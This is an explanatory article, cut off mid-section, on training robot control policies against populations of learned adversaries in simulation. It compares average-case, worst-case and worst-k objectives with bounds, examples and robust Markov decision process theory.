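# Training robust control policies against multiple adversaries: average-case versus worst-case objectives

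## What does it mean to train a control policy against adversaries?

A control policy is the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. In reinforcement learning, a training program finds this rule by trial and error. The robot acts, each action earns a numerical score, and the program adjusts the rule to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers usually train in a simulator, since practice on a real robot is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. But a simulator gets friction, masses and outside forces slightly wrong, so a policy that does well in simulation can do much worse on the real machine. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods researchers have tried for handling this "reality gap". In adversarial training, one family of these methods, a second learning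 program, the adversary, disturbs the robot during practice, within set limits, and the policy has to do its task anyway. A designer who uses several adversaries at once must also decide whether the policy should do well on average over all of them or against whichever one lowers its score most.

### The hopping robot

Much of this research uses the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. Three motorized hinges connect its torso, thigh, lower leg and foot, and its task is to hop forward. The Farama Foundation's documentation, *Hopper*, gives the exact rules for the current version.

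The state is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment. The Hopper's state has eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. An action is a set of three torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. The policy picks a new action every 0.008 seconds of simulated time.

The simulator gives the robot a reward after each action. The Hopper gets 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a negligible penalty for large torques (at most 0.003 per step). Hopping at two metres a second therefore earns about 3 points a step. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. It ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and the robot then loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining steps.

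The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Papers usually discount rewards during training and report the undiscounted total afterwards. Both totals vary from one episode to the next, because each episode starts from a slightly different position and the policy outputs a probability distribution over actions and samples from it. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over this randomness.

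The policy is a neural network, often a small one with two hidden layers of 64 units, and θ stands for its parameters. Policy-gradient methods improve θ directly. The program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and computes for every action an advantage, written Â, which estimates how much better that action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour from the same state. It then moves θ in the direction

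$$\hat{g} = \text{average over the batch of } \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t,$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so.

A single update that is too large can ruin a working policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits how far the policy's action probabilities may move in one update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which gets a similar effect with less computation by removing any gain from moving an action's probability more than, say, 20% from its old value. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with the 20% limit averaged 0.82, and the same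 algorithm without any limit averaged −0.39.

### A second learner with the opposite reward

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) observed in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force. If the floor has more friction than the simulator assumes, the robot moves as though something were pushing its foot backwards. A policy that copes with enough different pushes should therefore cope with many modelling errors too. Nobody can try every possible push, so their method, RARL, trains a second neural network to find the harmful ones.

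The adversary is thus a policy in its own right, with parameters φ. At every time step it reads the same state as the robot's policy and outputs a disturbance, and the simulator applies both. If the robot earns reward r on that step, the adversary earns −r. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum, because the two rewards always add up to nothing. Writing R(θ, φ) for the policy's expected return when adversary φ disturbs it, the training problem is

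$$\max_\theta \; \min_\phi \; R(\theta, \phi).$$

The formula's inner minimisation searches the allowed adversaries for the one that most lowers the return of a given policy θ. This lowest return is the policy's score, and the outer maximisation searches for the policy with the highest score.

Doing this exactly would mean training an adversary to completion after every small change to the policy, which would take far too much computation. Pinto and colleagues instead alternated between training the policy and training the adversary. Each round begins with both networks as the previous round left them. The program freezes the adversary and runs a batch of episodes in which the adversary disturbs the Hopper. It then uses the states, the robot's own actions and the rewards from those episodes for a TRPO update of θ. It repeats this for a set number of batches, during which the adversary acts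 as a fixed part of the physics. Then the program freezes the policy and runs fresh batches, this time using the adversary's actions and the negated rewards to update φ. On most tasks the whole procedure ran for 500 iterations.

On the Hopper, the trained adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pulled upwards to reduce its grip.

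The adversary has to keep learning, because a policy that trains for long against a frozen one can memorise its behaviour and cancel it. But when the two alternate, the policy trains against an adversary that has had a limited number of updates against a slightly older version of the policy. This adversary is not the true minimiser in the formula, and a stronger one may well exist.

### What the adversary may do, and how hard

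The RARL adversary applies forces to body parts that the designer chooses. On the Hopper, it applies a two-component force to the foot. The designer can use knowledge of the robot to aim the forces at its weak points, and these forces can do things that the robot's motors cannot.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, used the other common kind of adversary, which adds its own action to the robot's. If the policy commands the torques a and the adversary outputs ā, the simulator receives a + ā. No one has to choose which body parts the adversary acts on, and the same method works on any robot. But the range of disturbances is narrower, because the adversary can only produce effects that slightly inaccurate motors would produce. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that this excludes large changes in mass or friction. They suspect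 that this difference in design is one reason their results with a single adversary differ from those of Pinto and colleagues.

Either kind of adversary needs a limit on its strength. Vinitsky and colleagues clip each component of the adversary's action to between −0.25 and 0.25, a quarter of the robot's own range, and clip the robot's action separately. If the simulator clipped only the sum to between −1 and 1, a policy could weaken the adversary's effect by keeping its torques at the limit, since a command of 1 plus a disturbance of 0.25 would still come out as 1.

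The limit on the adversary is part of the problem's definition rather than another setting to tune. Let Φ be the set of adversaries that respect the limit. The worst-case score of a policy is then the minimum of R(θ, φ) over φ in Φ, and enlarging Φ can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged. With a limit of zero, Φ contains only adversaries that do nothing, and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. With no limit, the adversary can always knock the robot over, so every policy scores about equally badly and maximising the worst-case score gives no basis for choosing one. Pinto and colleagues also found that very large forces made learning unstable. "The strongest adversary" therefore always means the strongest within some stated Φ, and worst-case returns from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same Φ.

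### The test tasks and the role of chance

The Hopper task runs on MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and touch the ground. Three other MuJoCo tasks recur in research on adversaries. The Half-Cheetah is a two-dimensional running robot with a front and a back leg. The Farama Foundation describes Walker2d as the Hopper with a second leg, so that it can walk. The Ant moves in three dimensions on four legs, with eight hinges according to the *MuJoCo Ant Environment Documentation*.

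| Task | Body | Driven joints | Where the adversary of Pinto and colleagues pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, moves in a plane | 3 | foot |
| Half-Cheetah | front and back leg, moves in a plane | 6 | torso and both feet |
| Walker2d | two legs, moves in a plane | 6 | both feet |
| Ant | four legs, moves in three dimensions | 8 | not among their tasks |

A mistake has more serious consequences in some tasks than in others. In the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, an episode never ends early, so a robot that stumbles can recover and keep collecting reward. In Hopper, a single fall ends the episode, so an adversary needs to cause only one. This can make the gap between a harmless adversary and a dangerous one wide.

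Results also depend heavily on chance. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, and it determines everything random in a training run, including the networks' initial parameters, the small variations in the starting position, and the actions that the policy draws. The same seed reproduces the same run if the simulator version is also the same. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* documentation, even a change in the order of arithmetic operations between versions slightly alters the simulated motion. A different seed can lead to a very different policy, because the policy generates the data for its own updates. A small early difference therefore changes the later data, and the differences grow. Pinto and colleagues remark that on Walker2d only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produce a stable walk.

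Adversarial training adds to this because the adversary also starts from random parameters. Two runs with different seeds yield two policies and two adversaries, and the second adversary may push in ways that the first policy has never met. Researchers therefore repeat each experiment over several seeds, but the number varies widely. The PPO experiments used three per task, few enough that one lucky run can decide a comparison, while Vinitsky and colleagues used ten and Pinto and colleagues used fifty.

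### From one adversary to many

Vinitsky and colleagues explain the reason for using more than one adversary with the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind in a given place always comes from the north, the policy learns to lean north there, and the robot may topple when the wind stops or turns. Several adversaries can blow from different sides, so the policy has to learn to walk carefully enough to stay upright against all of them.

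A set of n adversaries in one training run is a population, which can be fixed or learning. The adversaries in a fixed population are trained beforehand and then frozen. The n returns R(θ, φ₁), …, R(θ, φₙ) then depend only on θ, and their mean and minimum are easy to estimate. The drawback is again that the policy may memorise the adversaries.

In a learning population, the adversaries change along with the policy. Vinitsky and colleagues draw one of the n adversaries uniformly at random at the start of each episode. After a batch of episodes, PPO updates the policy using all of them and each adversary using only those it took part in. The training objective doesn't reward the adversaries for differing from one another, so the method relies on random starting parameters and noise in the updates to make them diverge. If the total amount of simulation stays the same, each of five adversaries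 gets about a fifth of the training data that a single adversary would.

Training over a range of physical parameters differs from training against an adversary, though it leads to the same choice of objective. In domain randomisation, the program draws values such as a mass and a friction coefficient at the start of each episode and trains the policy on the average over these draws. For the Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues scaled both by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. No second learner takes part. The drawn values stay fixed for the whole episode whatever the robot does, whereas an adversary can wait to act until the robot is off balance.

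In all these settings, a policy may do well on average and still fail against one of the disturbances. Suppose one Hopper policy scores 3,000 against four of its five adversaries and 500 against the fifth, for a mean of 2,500, while another scores 2,300 against all five. The average-case objective, which maximises the mean return over the population with equal weights, ranks the first policy higher. The worst-case objective, which maximises the return against the adversary that lowers it most, ranks the second higher. The second is also the better choice if the policy is expected to meet the fifth adversary outside the simulator. Vinitsky and colleagues raise the same worry about domain randomisation, where a policy can give up performance under some parameters to gain it under others. Yet they draw their adversaries uniformly, which amounts to averaging, and report better robustness than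 with a single adversary. It is therefore unclear how much averaging reduces protection against the strongest adversary, or whether it reduces it at all once the adversaries learn too. The population used in training may also not include the strongest adversary for the finished policy.

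## What does a good average over fixed adversaries guarantee about the worst one?

If the adversaries are frozen, comparing the objectives becomes a matter of arithmetic. Write Rᵢ for R(θ, φᵢ), the policy's expected return against adversary i, and sort the n returns so that R₍₁₎ is the lowest and R₍ₙ₎ the highest. Each objective turns this list into a single score:

$$A(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i,\qquad M(\theta)=\min_i R_i,\qquad W_k(\theta)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_{(j)}.$$

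The average-case objective maximises A, the mean return over all the adversaries. The worst-case objective maximises M, the minimum return over them. The worst-k objective maximises W_k, the mean return over the k adversaries that lower the return most.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) proposed the worst-k objective in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* because they saw faults in both the worst-case and average-case objectives. In their example against the worst case, a helicopter controller's adversary can set the physical parameters to impossible values, so the controller gives up performance in real conditions to do better in conditions that never occur. They argued that averaging over every adversary gives too little weight to the worst ones.

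W₁ equals the minimum and Wₙ equals the mean. W_k never decreases as k grows, because each step adds a return at least as high as those already included.

Take two policies, P and Q, and three adversaries:

| Policy | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 | Mean | Worst-2 mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 10 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 55 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 55 |

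P has the higher mean, while Q has the higher minimum and worst-2 mean. But Q's lead on the worst-2 mean is small. If P scored 16 instead of 10 against adversary 3, its worst-2 mean would be 58, which is higher than Q's, although Q would still score 39 points more against that adversary. The mean is even less sensitive to P's score against adversary 3. If returns cannot be negative, P would have the higher mean whatever it scored there, since even a return of 0 would leave its mean at 66.7.

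### How far the minimum can fall below the mean

Suppose no policy can score more than Rmax against any adversary. The n returns add up to nA, and all of them except the lowest contribute at most (n − 1)Rmax. The lowest return must supply the rest, so

$$M \ge nA-(n-1)R_{\max}.$$

The same inequality is easier to read in terms of shortfalls, meaning distances below Rmax:

$$R_{\max}-M \le n\,(R_{\max}-A).$$

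The shortfall against the worst adversary is at most n times the average shortfall. With Rmax = 1, the guarantee weakens quickly as the population grows:

| Adversaries n | Minimum guaranteed by a mean of 0.9 | Mean needed to guarantee a minimum of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 20 | −1 | 0.985 |

If returns cannot be negative, a mean of 0.9 over ten or more adversaries guarantees nothing about the worst one.

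This is the best bound the mean alone can give, because some policies meet it exactly. With Rmax = 100, policy P has a guaranteed minimum of 3 × 70 − 200 = 10, which is also its actual minimum. For Q, the formula gives −25, but the actual minimum is 55. A policy with a better guarantee can therefore have a worse minimum, so measuring the minimum is more reliable than inferring it from the mean.

The bound also needs a realistic Rmax. A Hopper policy that averages 2,500 over five adversaries has a guaranteed minimum of 500 if no return can exceed 3,000. If Rmax is 3,500 instead, the guaranteed minimum is −1,500. The Hopper's speed has no fixed upper limit, so in practice Rmax is an estimate.

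A high average limits the fraction of adversaries that can cause a large shortfall, however many adversaries there are. If the average shortfall is 0.1, at most a fifth of them can cause a shortfall of 0.5 or more, since otherwise they alone would push the average above 0.1. In domain randomisation over a continuous range, only this kind of guarantee holds, because any single value of the friction has probability zero.

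The argument works for the worst-k mean too. Applying it to the k lowest returns gives

$$M \ge kW_k-(k-1)R_{\max},$$

which doesn't depend on n. With Rmax = 1, a worst-3 mean of 0.9 guarantees a minimum of 0.7 whether the population has three members or three hundred. Of course, a worst-3 mean of 0.9 is harder to reach in the larger population. Someone who knows only the overall mean can still bound the worst-k mean from below, because the other n − k returns contribute at most Rmax each:

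$$W_k \ge \frac{nA-(n-k)R_{\max}}{k}.$$

For ten adversaries and a mean of 0.9, the worst-5 mean is at least 0.8 and the worst-3 mean at least 0.67.

These inequalities also limit how much worst-case performance a designer can lose by choosing the average-case objective. Suppose some policy achieves a minimum of V. Its mean is at least V, so the policy with the highest mean also has a mean of at least V, and its minimum is at least nV − (n − 1)Rmax. The worst shortfall from Rmax under average-case training is therefore at most n times that of the best worst-case policy. By the same reasoning, it is at most k times as large under worst-k training. If Rmax is 1, the best achievable minimum is 0.9 and there are ten adversaries, the minimum could be as low as 0 under average-case training but no lower than 0.7 under worst-3 training. Both figures assume that training finds the true maximum of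 its objective, which neural-network training rarely does.

### Weights with a cap

The three scores are more alike than their formulas suggest. Imagine an opponent who knows the policy and draws one adversary at random at the start of each episode. The opponent chooses the probabilities q₁, …, qₙ but may not give any adversary more than 1/k. The lowest expected return that this opponent can cause is exactly the worst-k mean:

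$$W_k(\theta)=\min_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i R_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le \frac{1}{k},\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i=1.$$

The opponent does best by giving the most harmful adversary as much probability as the cap of 1/k allows, then the next most harmful, and so on until the probability runs out after k adversaries. When k = n, every adversary must get probability 1/n for the total to reach 1, so the score is the mean. When k = 1, the opponent can put all the probability on the most harmful adversary, so the score is the minimum.

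Average-case training is thus worst-case training against an opponent that cannot choose how often to use each adversary. The cap need not correspond to a whole k. For any cap c from 1/3 to 1, policy P scores 100 − 90c and policy Q scores 60 − 5c. In this example, Q, the safer policy, scores higher only when c exceeds 8/17, meaning that the opponent can use adversary 3 in more than about 47% of episodes.

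If a score gives the worst adversary weight w, the shortfall against that adversary is at most 1/w times the shortfall of the score. The factor 1/w is n for the mean over n adversaries, k for the mean over the worst k, and 1 for the minimum.

In training, the weights determine which episodes count. The gradient of each score is the weighted mean of the gradients of the individual returns, as long as there is no tie over which adversaries are worst. Worst-case training of policy P would therefore learn only from episodes against adversary 3. To find out that adversary 3 is the worst, the program has to run episodes against all three, and the estimates are noisy. Picking the lowest of several noisy estimates also makes the result too pessimistic. If two adversaries both hold the policy to a true return of 50, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10,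 the lower of the two estimates averages about 44. Average-case training avoids both problems, since it can draw adversaries uniformly without ranking them. (Some algorithms instead learn the weights gradually during training.)

The cut-off after k adversaries can be replaced by a gradual decline. You, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the worst case is often extremely rare, such as a power failure in a robot, and that users differ in how much they care about it. They rank the possible environments from worst to best for the current policy, with the rank x running from 0 to 1, and weight them by a function that never increases with x. One of their choices is

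$$(b+1)(1-x)^{b},$$

where a single number b sets the degree of caution. With b = 0 all environments count equally, and as b grows the score approaches the minimum. For three equally likely adversaries, b = 1 gives weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Policy P then scores 50 and policy Q 57.2.

Risk analysts call the worst-k mean the conditional value at risk. At level α, this is the mean of the worst fraction α of all outcomes. If the program draws an adversary uniformly and treats Rᵢ as the outcome, the worst-k mean is the conditional value at risk at level k/n. For the worst two of ten adversaries, the level is 20%. The cap also carries over, because the opponent may multiply the original probability of an outcome by at most 1/α.

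The mean, the worst-k mean and the minimum are all computed from expected returns, which don't show how much returns vary between episodes. Suppose a policy falls in one episode out of ten against every adversary. If its n expected returns are all equal, the three objectives are equal too, and none penalises the falls more than the others do. Averaging over only the lowest-return episodes would give the falls more weight, as the training method EPOpt does for robots with uncertain physics.

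### Adversaries outside the population

A policy with a good minimum return over the population can still do badly against other adversaries in the allowed set Φ. Dong and colleagues studied how closely a fixed population can approximate Φ. They measure the distance between two adversaries as the largest difference, over all policies, between a policy's returns against them. If every adversary in Φ is within ε of some member of the population, then every policy's minimum return over the population is at most ε above its minimum over Φ, because the member closest to the policy's worst adversary holds its return to within ε of that minimum.

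It is much less clear how many adversaries this takes. Dong and colleagues conclude that the number grows only in proportion to 1/ε. But their theorem gives a number of this size as a lower bound on the population it describes, so it doesn't show that this many adversaries are enough.

Dong and colleagues also analyse a population of adversaries drawn at random. If each draw has a probability p of landing close enough to the strongest adversary, all m draws miss with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. With p = 1%, it takes 299 draws to be 95% sure of at least one hit, and with p = 0.1% it takes 2,995. For a neural-network adversary, p could be far smaller. They assume that the probability of landing within a distance ε of the strongest adversary shrinks no faster than ε. In a space with d independent parameters, it typically shrinks in proportion to εᵈ, and even a small network has thousands of parameters.

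The result for random populations also holds only for a policy chosen before the adversaries are sampled. Training breaks this condition because it adapts the policy to the sampled adversaries, and the strongest adversary against the adapted policy may not be in the sample. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of population is practical to construct, and they train the adversaries instead.

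### Worst cases over a set of transition laws

Operations researchers had worked on the same choice between averages and worst cases well before anyone trained neural-network adversaries. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition law. The transition law P gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A frozen adversary simply changes this law. If φᵢ(ā | s) is the probability that adversary i applies disturbance ā in state s, the policy faces the transition law

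$$P_i(s' \mid s,a)=\sum_{\bar a}\varphi_i(\bar a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,\bar a).$$

A population of n frozen adversaries is therefore a list of n transition laws.

In a robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only that the true transition law lies in an uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) developed this theory for transition laws estimated from data. Because such estimates contain statistical errors, a policy that is optimal for the estimated law can do badly under the true one.

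The standard way to solve an ordinary Markov decision process is dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Iyengar showed that this also works for the worst case, using the equation

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible distributions over the next state after action a in state s. The program starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the result as its next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, the error is below 1% of its initial size after 44 passes.

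The equation holds only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the choice of distribution for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other. The minimum can then be taken separately at each state and action. Without this independence, the most harmful choice in one state might rule out the most harmful choice in the next, and no single law in the set would attain all the separate minima.

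For rectangular sets, computing a robust policy takes little computation beyond the ordinary solution in some cases. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) studied sets of distributions that fit the observed data about as well as the best estimate does, and found that solving for the worst case takes almost no more computation than solving the ordinary problem. In a shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, they note that with K candidate distributions for each state and action, the computation grows by a factor of K.

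### Why a population is harder than a rectangular set

A population of adversaries is generally not rectangular, since choosing adversary 1 fixes its behaviour in every state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how much this matters with a small decision problem. From a starting state, the robot takes one of two actions, moves to either a good state or a bad one, and then returns to the start. Only the good state yields a reward. Action 1 leads to it with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p.

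Suppose one adversary leaves the controls alone (p = 1) and another swaps them (p = 0). A policy that picks action 1 with probability x reaches the good state with probability x against the first adversary and 1 − x against the second. The mean is 1/2 for every x, so average-case training may end at x = 1, which never earns a reward against the second adversary. The worst-case objective is maximized at x = 1/2, which earns a reward half the time against each adversary.

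The set becomes rectangular if the opponent can choose separately for each action. This enlarged set includes a disturbance that neither adversary could produce, which sends both actions to the bad state. Every policy then scores zero, so the worst-case objective no longer distinguishes between policies either.

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, avoids this by keeping the actions within a state tied together and requiring independence only between states. Dynamic programming still works, but the best policy may have to choose its actions at random, as it does here. In a task with many states, even this condition greatly enlarges the set, because the opponent can switch from one adversary to another between states. Three adversaries and ten states allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The worst case over all these combinations is a lower bound on the worst case over the three adversaries, but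 it may be far below it.

No general method avoids the enlargement. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the two rectangular kinds of set are the only ones for which dynamic programming works with every reward function. For arbitrary sets, even computing the worst-case return of one policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. With a short list of adversaries, a program can avoid this difficulty by estimating the n returns one at a time and taking the lowest. But it still cannot use the robust equation to find the best policy, and has to rely on gradient steps that may stop at a local optimum.

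A single learning adversary, like the one Pinto and colleagues trained, fits the rectangular theory more closely. It can push differently in each state, and its choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, except through the limits of its network.

An adversary from a population also stays for the whole episode, so a policy with memory can work out which one it is facing. In Grand-Clément's example, such a policy tries action 1 once, sees where it leads, and reaches the good state every time after that. A policy that reads only the current state cannot identify its adversary this way, whichever objective it is trained on. Iyengar points out that policies without memory are generally not optimal against an opponent who must keep to one transition law. Nilim and El Ghaoui say that the problem with a fixed law seems hard to solve. They solve the version in which the law may change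 at every step, and use it as a pessimistic approximation.

### Averaging over transition laws

Robust Markov decision processes have a reputation for producing overcautious policies. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, illustrate the complaint with someone who wants to earn as much money as possible and can either found a company or teach at a school. The worst case of founding a company is bankruptcy, so a worst-case planner always teaches, however promising the company is. Their soft-robust objective replaces the minimum with an average over the uncertainty set:

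$$\bar J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\omega}\bigl[J_P(\pi)\bigr].$$

J_P(π) is the long-run average reward per step of policy π under the law P. The designer chooses ω, a probability distribution over laws, in advance. Giving harmful laws more weight in ω makes the policy more cautious.

This resembles average-case training on a population, except that Derman and colleagues assume ω draws the transition probabilities independently for each state. From this they derive that the soft-robust score equals the score under a single transition law, the ω-weighted average of all the laws. Training therefore reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning under that average law.

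The equality holds if the transition probabilities are redrawn at every visit to a state, but it can fail if one draw lasts for the whole run. Suppose a robot leaves state 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely, and leaves state 2 with probability 0.5. If the draw lasts, the robot spends 83% of its time in state 1 when the probability is 0.1 and 36% when it is 0.9, for an average of about 60%. With the averaged probability of 0.5, it spends 50% of its time there. A population adversary also lasts for a whole episode, so averaging over a population is not the same as training in averaged physics. For example, a wind that blows from the same side for the whole episode can push the robot over, even though the pushes would largely cancel out if the wind changed direction at random.

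The weights in ω also stay the same for every policy, whereas the opponent in the worst-k objective can choose new weights for each one. Suppose a designer notices that policy P does badly against adversary 3, and gives that adversary a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. P now scores 46 and Q scores 57, so the weighted average ranks Q, the safer policy, higher. But a third policy with returns of 10 against adversary 1 and 100 against each of the others would score 82 and beat both, even though it is as weak against adversary 1 as P is against adversary 3. Its worst-2 mean is 55 and its minimum is 10, the same as P's, so the worst-2 and worst-case objectives still rank Q above it.

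## Do the objectives still differ when the adversaries learn too?

Against frozen adversaries, a policy can reach a high mean while doing badly against one of them, but adversaries that learn can exploit that weakness. In the earlier comparison, policy P had returns of 100, 100 and 10 against three adversaries, and Q had 60, 60 and 55. Suppose the disturbances those adversaries produced make up the whole allowed set Φ, and each adversary now learns to produce whichever one lowers the return most. All three learn to produce the third disturbance against both policies. P's mean, worst-2 mean and minimum are then all 10, and Q's are all 55, so Q now scores higher on every objective.

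### Ideal adversaries make the scores equal

The same thing happens in general if every adversary is ideal, meaning that training finds the most harmful member of Φ for the current policy. Write T(θ) for the true minimum, the lowest return that any allowed adversary can cause:

$$T(\theta)=\min_{\phi\in\Phi}R(\theta,\phi).$$

Vinitsky and colleagues train the policy on its mean return while each of the n adversaries tries to lower it. Adversary i affects only the i-th term of the mean, so each term can reach its minimum independently of the others:

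$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\theta,\phi_i)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\phi_i}R(\theta,\phi_i)=T(\theta).$$

Every policy therefore gets the same score as it would against one ideal adversary, and the best policy is the same too.

The terms are harder to separate for the worst-k mean, because which adversaries count depends on the returns. But no return can be below T(θ), so neither can the mean of any k returns. If all n adversaries copy the strongest one, every return equals T(θ), and so does the worst-k mean. Its lowest possible value is therefore T(θ) for every k. Dong and colleagues prove the case k = 1, the population minimum, in their Lemma 3.

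The argument works for any score between the lowest and highest returns on the list, including the highest return itself. A designer who trained a policy only on its return against the weakest of n ideal adversaries would still be doing worst-case training.

The two objectives also have the same gradient. If one disturbance is the most harmful for the current policy, all n ideal adversaries produce it, so the average of their gradients is the gradient for that disturbance. Using n adversaries instead of one then only adds more episodes with that disturbance.

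Vinitsky and colleagues expect the adversaries to end up identical when the policy can fail in only one way, and to differ more as it can fail in more ways. Ideal adversaries can differ only if several disturbances tie for the most harmful. Such ties are common near a good policy. If a north wind harms their walking robot more than a south wind, the policy can usually raise its worst-case return by guarding more against the north wind, until both winds harm the robot equally.

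Yet one ideal adversary would be enough even there, because it responds to the policy and would switch to a south wind as soon as the robot leaned north. The robot learns to lean only because the training program freezes the adversary while the policy adapts. In Grand-Clément's two-action problem, where the adversary either leaves the controls alone or swaps them, the best policy against an ideal adversary picks each action half the time. If the program instead freezes the adversary at "leave alone" and trains the policy to completion, the policy learns to pick action 1 every time. The adversary then learns to swap the controls, the policy changes to action 2, and the cycle repeats. Whenever training stops, the policy gets no reward against one of the adversary's two choices.

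### Where excessive caution comes from

With ideal adversaries, then, averaging neither weakens protection nor makes an overcautious policy less cautious. The second point undermines one of the main arguments for the worst-k objective. Dong and colleagues argue that averaging over the worst k adversaries offsets the pessimism that arises when Φ contains unrealistic situations. They believe this also helps explain why Vinitsky and colleagues' method, which is the case k = n, succeeded.

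But in their formula each adversary can be any member of Φ. If Φ allows physically impossible settings for a helicopter, and those settings are the most harmful, all k ideal adversaries will choose them. The score is T(θ) for every k, so changing k cannot change the best policy. Dong and colleagues come close to this conclusion after Lemma 3, where they remark that the true benefit of a population lies "in the optimization process" and not in the final solution. The remark also applies to the worst-k objective, which they then introduce to fix overcautious solutions.

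The worst-k mean can still reduce caution if the adversaries are imperfect. Suppose a helicopter policy scores 20 under impossible settings and 60 under the worst realistic ones, and k = 3. If one of the three adversaries has found the impossible settings and the other two have found the worst realistic ones, the worst-3 mean is 46.7. It falls to 33.3 if two have found the impossible settings, and to 20 if all three have. The worst-k mean therefore reduces caution less as the adversaries improve, and training them longer produces a more cautious policy even if k stays the same. A frozen population behaves differently because its members cannot all move to the same settings.

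Imperfect adversaries may also make matters worse by finding the impossible settings, which are extreme and perhaps easy to find, and missing a subtler but realistic disturbance. The policy then wastes effort on the impossible settings and has no protection against the realistic disturbance. *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) attributes over-optimism to a hard inner minimisation and over-pessimism to a badly chosen Φ, and observes that the two "do not balance out each other". Its method looks for the worst distribution over adversaries and trains the policy on a lower quantile of its return under that distribution. Searching for a distribution makes a difference here only if the choice is restricted. Expected return is a weighted average, so an opponent free to choose the weights would put all the probability on the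 strongest adversary, and the expected return would again be T(θ).

A more direct remedy is to remove the unrealistic disturbances from Φ. Another is to prevent the adversaries from coinciding. Hsu and Pajic note in *Robust Control via Adversarial Training* that a training program can keep the adversaries sufficiently distinct while it updates them. This rule breaks the equivalence, since n adversaries can no longer all copy the strongest one, but its effect depends on how "distinct" is defined. Two networks with very different parameters can push the robot in almost the same way, so requiring a minimum distance between parameters may change nothing.

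Some of the lost performance may have nothing to do with Φ. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, studied adversaries that slightly alter what the policy observes. In their theory, the adversary may make only alterations that leave the best action unchanged. Ordinary training and worst-case training then have the same best policy, so perfect worst-case training would cost no performance at all. Actual training did cost a lot:

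| Task | Training | Return without attack | Return under the most harmful of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ordinary | 3,081 | 79 |
| Hopper | adversarial | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Half-Cheetah | ordinary | 5,048 | −213 |
| Half-Cheetah | adversarial | 1,412 | 1,079 |

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the strongest adversaries, which create extra stationary points, policies where training stops because the gradient is zero even though much better policies exist. Their method therefore adjusts the adversary's strength during training. Another explanation of why averaging over imperfect adversaries might help, then, is that it might make the policy easier to train without changing which policy is best. The evidence for this is indirect, since a mixed population differs from one weakened adversary, and altering observations differs from applying forces to the robot's body.

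### How the adversaries' errors separate the objectives

Real adversaries are never ideal. Let eᵢ be the error of adversary i, the amount by which the policy's return against it exceeds the true minimum:

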